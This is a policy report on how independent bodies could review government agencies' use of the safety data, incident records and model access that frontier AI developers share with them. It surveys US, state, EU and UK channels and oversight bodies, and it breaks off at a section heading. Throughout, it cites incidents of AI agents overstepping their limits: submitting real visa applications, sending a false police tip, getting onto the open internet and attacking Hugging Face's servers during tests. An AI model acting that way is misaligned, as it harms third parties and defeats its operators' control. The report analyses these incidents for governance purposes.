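# Reviewing how governments use the safety data that frontier AI developers share with them

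## What developers give governments, and what review after the fact means

Companies that build the most capable AI models now give governments a good deal of information about what those models can do and how they have gone wrong. Agencies use it to test models before release, warn owners when a model has entered their systems without permission, and decide what rules to write. The same information would help an agency that wanted to punish a company, break into a computer network or favour one supplier over another. One safeguard against such uses is after-the-fact review, in which an independent body examines what an agency has already done with the information and reports on its conduct. Lawyers also call this retrospective or ex post review.

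In October 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, told the State Department that a model it was testing had filed visa applications. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It filed 20 incomplete applications, and the department processed none of them. A department official said nobody had hacked or compromised its systems, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Anthropic also briefed the White House. The company did not name the agency in its public account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026),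 partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the systems involved and partly because the organisations had asked it not to.

Anthropic's disclosure went to the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI created that month, so officials with quite different jobs can now read it. ("Super intelligence" is the term that US official documents now use for AI.) The force's leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which takes companies to court over unfair and deceptive practices, the head of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary who oversees weapons research. The officials responsible for intelligence, consumer protection and weapons research could each find a use for the disclosure. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael will build the system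 through which AI companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. In its statement on the episode, which Curi and colleagues printed in full, the force told companies that notification "is not optional". The statement listed companies' obligations to the government but set no limit on what agencies may do with the information they receive.

### What the data consists of

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In a single run, testers give the model a task in a controlled environment and log its actions for review (Fortune, 2026). In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude had got out onto the open internet.

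Testers often remove a model's safeguards first, because a model that refuses dangerous requests shows little about what it could do if it stopped refusing. In remarks carried by PBS, Anthropic said it tests before release because it does not yet know what the model is capable of. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the models in those three incidents were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards, as was a model that took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). An agency with the same access as the testers therefore has a more dangerous model than the one the public can buy.

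An incident record is a report, log or transcript of an event in which a model or its controls failed. In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA published guidance that defines one kind of event, the control incident. As Hoefer summarises it, an AI agent in a control incident takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. The definition excludes events in which an attacker tricked the agent into those actions. The guidance also covers near-misses, which stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. The visa applications look like a control incident, since nobody attacked the model or told it to use the real site.

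In this report, "safety data" means the evaluation results, risk assessments, incident records and model access that developers share with governments. State laws, EU law and voluntary agreements together govern this sharing, but they leave gaps.

Governments need the data mainly because they cannot get it any other way. On 18 July a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police had the tip in their system from that day, marked as spam, but could not know that a machine had written it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, has asked the large AI companies to share incident details immediately so that governments can understand events in real time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* connects his request to an OpenAI agent that entered an Australian health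 statistics portal in June, a breach that Australia learned of in September from an e-mail to a public mailbox. Hoefer also makes a longer-term case that one odd event proves little, but many reports together can show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them.

### Five ways to misuse it

The most obvious misuse is a leak, in which an official passes the data to someone unauthorized or an intruder takes it from an agency that guarded it badly. The developer may lose trade secrets, but others will often suffer more. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which a Claude model found a script on a university's server that returned any file a visitor asked for, including the script's own code. That code had a flaw that let the model run commands on the server. Anthropic's public account only outlines the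 incident. A full incident record would give an attacker the remaining details, and unless the university had already repaired the flaw, it would bear the damage even though it never agreed to share anything with a federal agency.

Enforcement against the company that reported is harder to classify. Hoefer points out that a candid record may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, which is what a prosecutor or a plaintiff would want to establish. When a law obliges a company to report and a regulator acts on the report, the regulator is doing its job. It is misuse when an agency obtains a record for one purpose, such as learning how a control failed, and uses it to build a case that the terms of sharing ruled out. Real cases fall in between. OpenAI told the European Union's AI Office that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing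 AI models, and the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) write that it is unclear whether the law obliged OpenAI to report the attack. Enforcement harms the reporting company first, and later harms the public if other companies respond by writing less down.

Officials can apply political or commercial pressure without a legal case, for example by mentioning an embarrassing incident during a contract negotiation or policy dispute. The US government has put pressure on Anthropic by other means. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* lists a presidential order of February 2026 that federal agencies stop using the company's technology, a Pentagon designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, and export controls on two of its models from 12 to 30 June. The order and the designation followed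 a dispute over the company's refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses. One court has permanently blocked a key designation, and an appeals court has upheld another. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House justified the export controls on security grounds, saying Anthropic had made a model available to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

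This makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that an agency would use safety data to pressure a developer, though none of it is evidence that one has. Anthropic now lists something close to this possibility among its business risks. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the company warned, in a filing to the US securities regulator, that government bodies might single it out for investigations, licensing restrictions or visa actions against its staff. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the passage shows only what Anthropic fears. Such pressure would harm the company, its employees and, where it influences a contract, its competitors or customers.

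Offensive use of a vulnerability means that an agency learns of a flaw from safety data and keeps it for its own attacks instead of having the owner fix it. Hoefer describes no such use. The worry arises because the new US guidance opens channels for sharing incidents with the NSA, which defends American systems and also breaks into foreign ones. Giving the agency access to a model with its safeguards off is more worrying, because it could use the model to look for new flaws. People who run or depend on the affected software, in any country, would be harmed and would probably never find out why.

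The agency that received the data may also pass it to another agency, another government or a contractor without the supplier's consent, which is known as onward transfer. An official may think it negligent not to send a report to a colleague with a related problem. But OpenAI, for example, lets organisations that its agents have affected choose whether it names them in public, and an agency that receives the data without knowing of that choice could name them against their wishes. The data can also leak from each new holder, which may have its own rules about prosecution or secrecy. The developer loses control of its information, and so do third parties whose systems or personal details appear in a transcript.

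### Whose conduct is under review

Most of what politicians and journalists call AI oversight concerns developers. In a follow-up to a letter of 10 August, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic had noticed anomalous activity in its test environments before 23 July, whether the company had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. Anthropic has also engaged METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the cybersecurity incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR has access to transcripts and to employees whom the company has allowed to share confidential information.

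The subject here is oversight of the government agencies that receive developers' data. Casar's questions, applied to an agency, are whether anyone there noticed an unusual use of the visa report, whether the agency logged who opened it, and who reads the log. An investigator assigned to examine the developer will not answer them. The two kinds of oversight also affect each other, because every rule that makes developers disclose more gives the government more information it could misuse. A strict reporting duty with no check on the recipient may make companies less candid than a loose one would, though that depends on how far they trust the recipient to begin with.

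### Control before, during and after use

Independent checks can take place before, during or after an agency's use of the data. Before use, someone outside the agency can decide whether it may have the data or use it for a particular purpose, which is usually called prior authorisation. During use, technical and supervisory controls can restrict who opens a file, block copying and raise an alarm. Afterwards, a reviewer can go through the records of what the agency did.

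Before anyone uses the visa report, an independent official might allow the State Department to read it to secure its website, but refuse it to the Federal Trade Commission. During use, the system holding the report would record each reader and block attempts to forward it. Six months later, a reviewer could compare the list of readers with the reasons they gave and ask what happened to the copies. Prior authorisation can prevent harm, but it delays urgent work and requires the approver to judge uses that nobody has yet tried. Controls during use depend heavily on the agency's own systems and staff. A later reviewer has the most evidence, because there are actions to examine by then, but can prevent the least harm.

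Intelligence agencies are the nearest precedent, because they also hold information in secret that other people would rather they did not have. Governments came to review them largely after the fact, mostly for practical reasons. Agencies argued that operations could not wait for an outsider's permission, and they collected too much for anyone to approve item by item. Presidents and ministers resisted giving anyone else a veto over national security. People under surveillance did not know about it, so they could hardly complain or sue. Legislatures tended to create permanent review bodies only after a scandal, when the task was to examine what had already happened. There are exceptions, such as the special court in the United States that approves some kinds of surveillance in advance.

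Only some of those reasons carry over to safety data. Unlike the target of a wiretap, a developer knows that the government has its information and can object to the terms before handing it over. But it cannot see what the government does with the information afterward, and a company that hopes for government contracts may not want to ask. The university with the flawed server is closer to the wiretap target, since it may not know which agencies have read about its server.

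### Three tests for a review

Review after the fact works if it detects misuse, does so in time, and changes the agency's conduct. A review can meet one of these criteria and fail the others, so the following chapters apply each one separately.

Detection is the hardest to measure, because nobody knows how much misuse there was to find. A review that finds none may mean that the agency behaved well or that the reviewer looked in the wrong place. Misuse is easier to detect when it leaves a record, such as an e-mail sending a transcript to another agency. An official who reads a transcript and later takes a harder line in a contract meeting leaves almost no trace.

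Timeliness depends on the detection lag, the time between the start of a misuse and its discovery by a reviewer. The developers' searches of their own records roughly show how long this can take. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. OpenAI identified the June breach in Australia in August, during a review of 50 petabytes of data in which AI flagged material for people to check. Sources disagree about when the visa applications were filed. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, which would make the lag over a year, while *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, from HuffPost's Greek edition, puts all 20 in 2026. These companies searched their own logs with their own tools, an advantage most outside reviewers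 of a government agency can't expect to have. However, Anthropic began its search only in July, so part of the lag reflects when it started to look.

How long a review can wait depends on the type of misuse. A reviewer who discovers improper enforcement while the case is still open can get it stopped. A review cannot undo the leak of a transcript, even if it takes place the following week, but it can help prevent further leaks.

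An agency changes its conduct when it does something differently in a way that an outsider could verify. After its own retrospective review, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. An agency might similarly delete copies it should not have kept, withdraw an official's access or drop a case. Accepting a reviewer's recommendation does not meet this test if the agency then carries on as before.

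## List what is shared, with whom and for what uses

A reviewer begins by listing the channels through which safety data reaches government, because the rules may differ between them. For example, an official may be allowed to quote a company's incident record in an enforcement memo if the record reached her agency through one channel, but not if it came through another. For each channel, the reviewer needs to know what developers share, when it is due, who receives it, what the recipient may use it for, whether the recipient may pass it on, which confidentiality rules apply, and who is responsible for checking the recipient. Without knowing the permitted uses, the reviewer can describe what an agency did with a record but can't judge whether it was allowed.

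The terms are scattered across contracts, voluntary guidance, statutes and, in one case, a statement to the press.

### US testing agreements

The most sensitive material reaches the US government through agreements between developers and a Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. The centre was called CAISI until autumn 2026, when it became CAISSI. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, so five developers now take part. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* describes the newer agreements as covering evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and targeted research. Developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced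 or removed.

The stated purpose is national security testing, which does little to limit the work. CAISI might test whether a model can find flaws in banking software so that the developer can strengthen its safeguards before release. Another agency might use the same model to find flaws in a foreign ministry's software and call that national security work too. A reviewer would need to read the agreement to decide whether it allows the second use, but the centre has announced these agreements without publishing their full terms.

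The terms also change. MeriTalk reports that the centre renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. An official who used OpenAI's evaluation results in 2025 may have been following terms that no longer apply. The reviewer therefore needs every version of the agreements, with dates, and should judge each use by the version in force on the day it occurred.

Other agencies can learn of results without asking for a copy. In November 2024 the centre set up a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, with members from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. If an official from another department hears a result in a meeting, that arguably counts as onward transfer, but the only record may be an attendance list.

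Two general statutes partly make up for the missing terms. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information from people who request it. Both statutes deal with disclosure to outsiders, so neither prevents an official who lawfully holds a company's evaluation results from raising them in a contract dispute.

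### The October 2026 key practices

The second federal channel is for incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduced the term "control incident". This guidance sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The last three concern reporting.

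The agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent that makes unauthorised payments, operates physical machinery without permission or contacts outsiders on its own initiative, so an incident need not involve hacking. When NSA (2026) announced the guidance four days later, it described control incidents more narrowly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The guidance also counts actions that affect no one outside the company. A company that follows the announcement might therefore not report an episode that a company following the full text would. A reviewer who compares what two developers sent should check which description each followed before concluding that one of them withheld something.

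According to National Law Review's summary, companies should first make any reports the law requires, including those to CISA and law enforcement. They should then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. One incident can therefore leave records with four federal recipients, two of which have them because the company volunteered them.

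Companies are also supposed to notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised and to share timelines and transcripts with that party's responders. Government can therefore receive this data as a victim. In the case of the visa applications, the State Department was the affected party, so it could receive a full transcript, while CAISSI would receive a shorter account as the body that collects incident reports. The State Department needs the transcript to secure its website. If it later sent the transcript to prosecutors, it would be sharing the material for a different purpose.

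Companies should preserve much more evidence than they should send. They should keep model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), intermediate versions saved during training, network logs, records of the model's reasoning, and actions that the agent attempted but its controls rejected. This evidence stays with the company at first, but an agency that has read a short report will know it exists and may ask for it. The inventory should therefore list follow-up requests as well as the original report.

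In National Law Review's summary of the reporting practices, companies are responsible for every step. The summary includes no deadline for the voluntary reports and no commitment by CAISSI or the NSA about how they will use them. It also notes that the agencies did not address legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, and advises companies to have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. Companies that take this advice will probably send more guarded reports, and agencies will learn less from them.

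The agencies could have limited onward transfer with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams use to tell recipients how far they may share something. They already use these labels and marked the guidance itself "TLP:CLEAR", which means that it can be shared without restriction. A developer could put a stricter label on its own report, such as red, which limits it to named recipients. The labels are a convention without legal force, but an agency that accepted a report marked red and then circulated it would at least have broken a written condition.

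Better rules for sharing incident information may follow. NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) lists sharing incident information and clarifying who is responsible for what among the areas for future work.

Congress limited how agencies may use company reports in a 2022 law on cyber incidents known as CIRCIA. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Federal agencies may use those reports only for listed purposes, and they may not regulate a company, including through enforcement, based on information obtained solely from its own report. A reviewer could check a case file against that rule. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* notes that the final regulation, which will determine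 which organisations must report, was still with the White House on 11 November 2026. It is uncertain whether AI developers will be among them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force has made the broadest demand, and that demand has the weakest legal basis. Hoefer reports that the force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy any harm quickly. Yet Fischer and Presta find no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such incidents. MeriTalk reports that on 17 October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the force's chair, presented the visa applications as a reason the force was considering mandatory reporting. About a week earlier, the force had told companies that notification was not optional.

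"Immediately" also needs a starting point. OpenAI waited a month before telling Australia about the breach of its health statistics portal. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. A company that reports on first suspicion will send the government guesses, some of them wrong, about its own staff and other people's systems. The reviewer should record which reports were preliminary, because relying on a guess after the company has corrected it is a different mistake from misusing a finished report.

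The force adopted its charter on 15 October. Stan reports that this started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. MeriTalk reports that the force has 120 days to send recommendations to the president and that it was created on 4 October; counted from then, the deadline would be 1 February. At the charter meeting, the force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and what it called "model control and accountability". It discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan relays from Bloomberg. Any limit on how officials may use the reports that companies were already sending would have had to come from existing law.

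On 12 November Emil Michael, who is building the reporting system, told the task force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates they agreed: an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee carry out a first compliance review by 31 January. These dates all concern controls inside the companies, and the article gives no date for the reporting system.

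Michael also promised on 4 November that the force would publish all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI labs within a week or two. He wanted the public to have confidence that "these companies are going to do the right thing", The Straits Times reported in *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. A list drawn up for that purpose would help someone reviewing companies more than someone reviewing agencies, who needs the rules that bind officials.

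Until Michael's system exists, a reviewer has the force's public statements and any correspondence between officials and the company from when it made its report. The correspondence is better evidence. If Anthropic's cover letter said that the visa report was for securing the State Department's website, and an official accepted it without objection, that letter may be the closest thing the channel has to a purpose limit.

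### The offer to limit liability

The same 12 November meeting addressed fears that reporting would lead to punishment, but the two published accounts disagree about who would benefit. CNA's report, based on an administration statement, says officials discussed ways for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian article relaying Bloomberg, says the aim was to get AI companies to report serious security incidents. Its source, an unnamed official, said the force had urged agencies to limit legal liability for such incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension. Officials at the meeting thought the standards agencies had been using to act on cyber incidents might be out of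 date and might discourage companies from sharing information.

Neither account cites an order, a memorandum or a rule. Without a written text, a reviewer cannot tell whether an agency that opens a case has broken a commitment or declined to follow a suggestion, or whether the 12 months run from the incident, the report or the meeting.

Even a clear text might protect companies less than it appears to. A limit on liability stops an agency from punishing a company for an incident only until the limit expires, whereas a limit on use stops the agency from using the report for other purposes and can continue after any deadline. If an agency agreed to take no action over the visa applications for a year, it would still have Anthropic's report on file after that year, including whatever the report revealed about the company's engineers. A promise by federal agencies also would not bind state prosecutors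 or private plaintiffs.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. According to *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Bracewell, the founding memorandum makes the task force the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. This role does not entitle prosecutors to incident reports, but it gives an official who holds one an obvious person to send it to. The reviewer can ask for the correspondence between the two bodies.

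In the interview on 17 October, Clayton said he wanted the public to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", and that he also wanted "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with the companies. A government can police companies and have candid dialogue with them if the people who receive candid reports are separate from those who bring cases, or if a rule limits what the two groups share. The force has not published such a rule.

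### State laws

California is the only one of the three states discussed here whose reporting law is already in force. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force, within 24 hours. The largest developers also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

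SB 53 is more explicit about secrecy than any of the federal channels. Reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain them by request. The Office of Emergency Services and the state attorney general can send reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. SB 53 puts no conditions on what a federal agency does with a report it receives, so a company's report could end up with the NSA or the Federal Trade Commission.

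From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year. The summary will help outsiders see how often models fail, but not how officials handled the reports. The state could publish a separate annual table showing how many reports it passed on, to which agencies and for what reasons. The table would not identify any company if the numbers were large enough, but at present they would probably be very small.

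New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that both set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and define an incident essentially as California does. New York has put its law under a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and is used to fining them. In California, companies report to an office whose main work is responding to emergencies. A reviewer could therefore find the same use of a report routine in one of these two states and odd in the other.

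### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to supplying all seven facts. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a developer. Article 92 lets the Commission, or outside experts it appoints, evaluate a model through a technical interface or by examining source code. Requests under either article must state their legal basis and purpose, so a reviewer can compare the request with what the Commission later did.

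Under Article 78, authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, request only strictly necessary data, keep it secure, and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. They can share it with one another and with regulators outside the EU that have signed adequate confidentiality arrangements. The article does not prevent public warnings or override duties under criminal law. It does not assign anyone to check that the Commission follows these rules.

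A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, adds deadlines. Developers that sign it commit to sending an initial report within two days if their model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if it is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. They have longer to report other kinds of harm. Each deadline is counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

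European and American companies would therefore bring different complaints to a reviewer. The AI Office enforces the AI Act and obtains incident reports partly to investigate the developers that send them, so a company could hardly call such an investigation misuse. It would have a stronger case if Commission staff used a report in trade talks, or to decide which company should win a computing contract, because neither use involves applying the Act.

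### The United Kingdom

AISI has no legal power to demand models, so it tests them by agreement. The government has published memoranda of understanding with developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. These set out aims for cooperation but are not legally binding. The government has not published detailed terms for how AISI handles a particular model, such as who may run it without safeguards or when staff must delete their copies.

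Developers who rely on this arrangement are trusting AISI's reputation. That gives them some protection, because a company that disliked what happened to its last model could withhold the next one, but only if it found out. British freedom of information law has exemptions for information given in confidence and for commercial interests. Much like those in American law, they protect companies against public requests but do not restrict how the government uses the information internally.

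In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results together. For joint tests, the reviewer must establish which institute held the model and whose terms covered the results, because British and American officials might have access to the same file under different rules.

### The Hugging Face breach, channel by channel

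The attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July 2026 fell outside most of the channels that existed at the time.

No public term of OpenAI's testing agreement with CAISI obliged the company to report an attack that happened during its own evaluation, and the key practices and the Super Intelligence Force did not yet exist. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI. This follows from SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Breaking into a company's servers does not by itself meet either condition. Fischer and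 Presta think no breakout so far has clearly met the standard. New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines, but these would probably have made no difference because both states use much the same definition.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to notify the EU, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably leaves out the Hugging Face attack. The definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and the code of practice sets a five-day limit for reporting serious breaches. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, so if that limit applied, an initial report was due by 25 July. GovAI points out that the EU's rules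 do not require an independent investigation of an incident, so the quality of the record depends on what the company sends and what the office asks for.

These definitions also affect how well a report is protected. Article 78 applies to information that authorities obtain in carrying out their tasks, so the AI Office owes OpenAI confidentiality whether or not the company had to report. California's exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents. If OpenAI had sent California a voluntary account of an event below the threshold, someone requesting the records could have argued that the exemption did not apply, leaving the company to rely on general protections such as those for trade secrets. A company that reports more than it must could therefore end up with less protection, which could discourage voluntary reporting.

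The same breach today would lead to many more copies of the report in Washington. It fits the definition of a control incident, so the key practices would have OpenAI report it to CAISSI and the NSA, and the Super Intelligence Force would expect to be told immediately. The reports would probably describe how the agents got into Hugging Face, including any flaws they used. If OpenAI reported before Hugging Face had fixed those flaws, several federal offices would know a working way into Hugging Face's servers. None of the federal channels has a published rule against an office keeping that knowledge for its own use.

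The table lists the seven facts for each channel, with the Hugging Face breach in the last row. "None stated" means that published texts and accounts of the channel contain no rule on the point.

| | US testing agreements | US key practices | Super Intelligence Force | US state laws | EU AI Act and code | UK AISI agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is shared | Models before and after release, some without safeguards | Control incidents and near-misses | Incidents involving a developer's models | Critical safety incidents; in California, also summaries of internal risk assessments | Serious incidents; documents and model access on demand | Models for testing |
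| Deadline | None stated | None stated | "Immediately", with no starting point | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk; New York and Illinois: 72 hours from 2027 | Without undue delay; under the code, five days for a serious cyber breach | None stated |
| Recipient | CAISSI | CAISSI and the NSA, after any legally required reports | The force, until Michael's system exists | California: Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | AI Office | AISI |
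| Permitted uses | National security testing and research; no limit stated | None stated | None stated | California: none stated | Applying the AI Act; delete when no longer needed | Testing and research; not legally binding |
| Onward transfer | None stated | None stated | None stated | California: legislature, governor, state agencies, federal government | Other authorities; foreign regulators with confidentiality arrangements | None stated |
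| Confidentiality | General federal law | General federal law | General federal law | California: exempt from public records requests | Article 78 | Exemptions in freedom of information law |
| Named reviewer of the recipient | None stated | None stated | None stated | California: none stated | None stated | None stated |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | No public duty to report | Not yet published | Not yet created | California: threshold not met; others not in force | OpenAI notified the AI Office, which opened an investigation | No duty to report |

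## Choose the reviewing body

No channel through which governments receive safety data has a designated reviewer for how the recipient uses it, so any review has to come from a body whose general powers cover the agency. Suppose a State Department official sent Anthropic's visa report to prosecutors. The department's inspector general could investigate the official, a congressional committee could question the secretary of state, and a judge could consider the matter if the prosecutors brought a case. Each would see only part of what happened. A reviewer's usefulness depends mainly on who appoints and removes it, what starts a review, what it can compel, whether it can bind the agency, and what it publishes.

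### Six kinds of reviewer

An inspector general works inside a US department, audits and investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. In the large departments and at the NSA, the president appoints inspectors general and the Senate confirms them. At smaller agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, the agency's own leaders choose them. The president may dismiss those he appoints. In 2022, after several dismissals in Donald Trump's first term, Congress required the president to give it 30 days' notice of any dismissal and "detailed and case-specific reasons", according to Law & Crime. An inspector general can open an inquiry after a tip, at Congress's request or on her own initiative, and has a legal right to see the department's records. She can recommend changes and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but cannot give the department orders. She normally publishes her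 unclassified reports. The defense secretary and the attorney general can stop some inquiries on national security grounds, though Congress must then hear why.

Legislative committees are further from the agency. Party leaders choose the members of the House and Senate intelligence committees, which can investigate anything in their field and issue subpoenas. The committees cannot order an agency to act, but Congress can change the law or cut the agency's budget. The committees decide what to release, and much of their work stays classified. The majority party usually controls subpoenas, so a committee has less reason to issue them when the president belongs to that party. In Britain, the prime minister nominates the members of the Intelligence and Security Committee after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. The prime minister can also remove passages from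 the committee's reports if publishing them would harm the intelligence agencies' work.

Courts and tribunals can bind an agency, but someone has to bring them a case. The chief justice selects the 11 judges of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court from among federal judges, and the president can't remove them. The government applies to the court for approval of certain surveillance and must report its own breaches of the court's orders. The judges can then refuse to renew an approval or require the government to delete what it collected. Their rulings are secret, but the government must release public versions of the significant ones.

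Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal instead hears complaints from people who believe an intelligence agency has treated them unlawfully. The monarch appoints its members on the government's advice and can remove them only if both Houses of Parliament ask. The tribunal can demand evidence from the agencies, order them to destroy records and award compensation. It publishes its important judgments, but a person whose complaint fails usually learns only that the tribunal made no finding in their favour. The university with the flawed server would have trouble using such a tribunal because it may not know it has grounds to complain.

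Standing expert bodies don't have to wait for a complaint. Four of them show how much the design can vary:

- The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats. The president appoints its members, with the Senate's consent, for six-year terms, and it needs three members to act, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). It chooses its own subjects within counterterrorism, can see classified material and gives advice that nobody has to follow. It publishes what it can.
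- Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner must be a current or former senior judge. The prime minister makes the appointment after the country's most senior judges recommend a candidate, and Parliament must normally agree to a removal. The commissioner's inspectors visit agencies regularly, and fellow judges approve many warrants in advance. The prime minister can redact the annual report before Parliament sees it.
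- Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can review any national security or intelligence activity in any federal department. The cabinet appoints its members after the prime minister consults the other parties, and can remove them only for cause. It can demand almost any document, but it can only recommend changes. Its annual reports go to Parliament.
- Germany's Independent Control Council consists of six senior federal judges, whom a parliamentary panel elects for 12 years, and a staff that checks operations afterwards. It can stop unlawful surveillance by the foreign intelligence service. Its remit covers little else, and it reports mainly to the panel in secret.

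Audit offices such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, check whether an agency has followed its own rules and managed its money well. Congressional committees request most of the GAO's reviews. The GAO has a right to agencies' records, publishes nearly everything that isn't classified, and can recommend changes but not order them. The president appoints its head, the comptroller general, for 15 years after congressional leaders suggest candidates, but only Congress can begin a removal. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. This limits the GAO's powers, but it also helps explain why the president cannot simply dismiss its head. Britain's National Audit Office, whose head serves for ten years, has similar protection.

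A government can also appoint one person. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is a senior lawyer appointed by the home secretary for a fixed term. The reviewer has security clearance, examines how the terrorism laws work, choosing which topics to cover, and sends reports that the home secretary must lay before Parliament. The reviewer has no statutory power to demand documents and relies on the agencies' cooperation, whereas Australia's equivalent can summon witnesses and require papers. Neither reviewer can bind the government. A single reviewer can start work within weeks, but a minister who dislikes the reports can decline to renew the appointment.

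### Who can review each recipient

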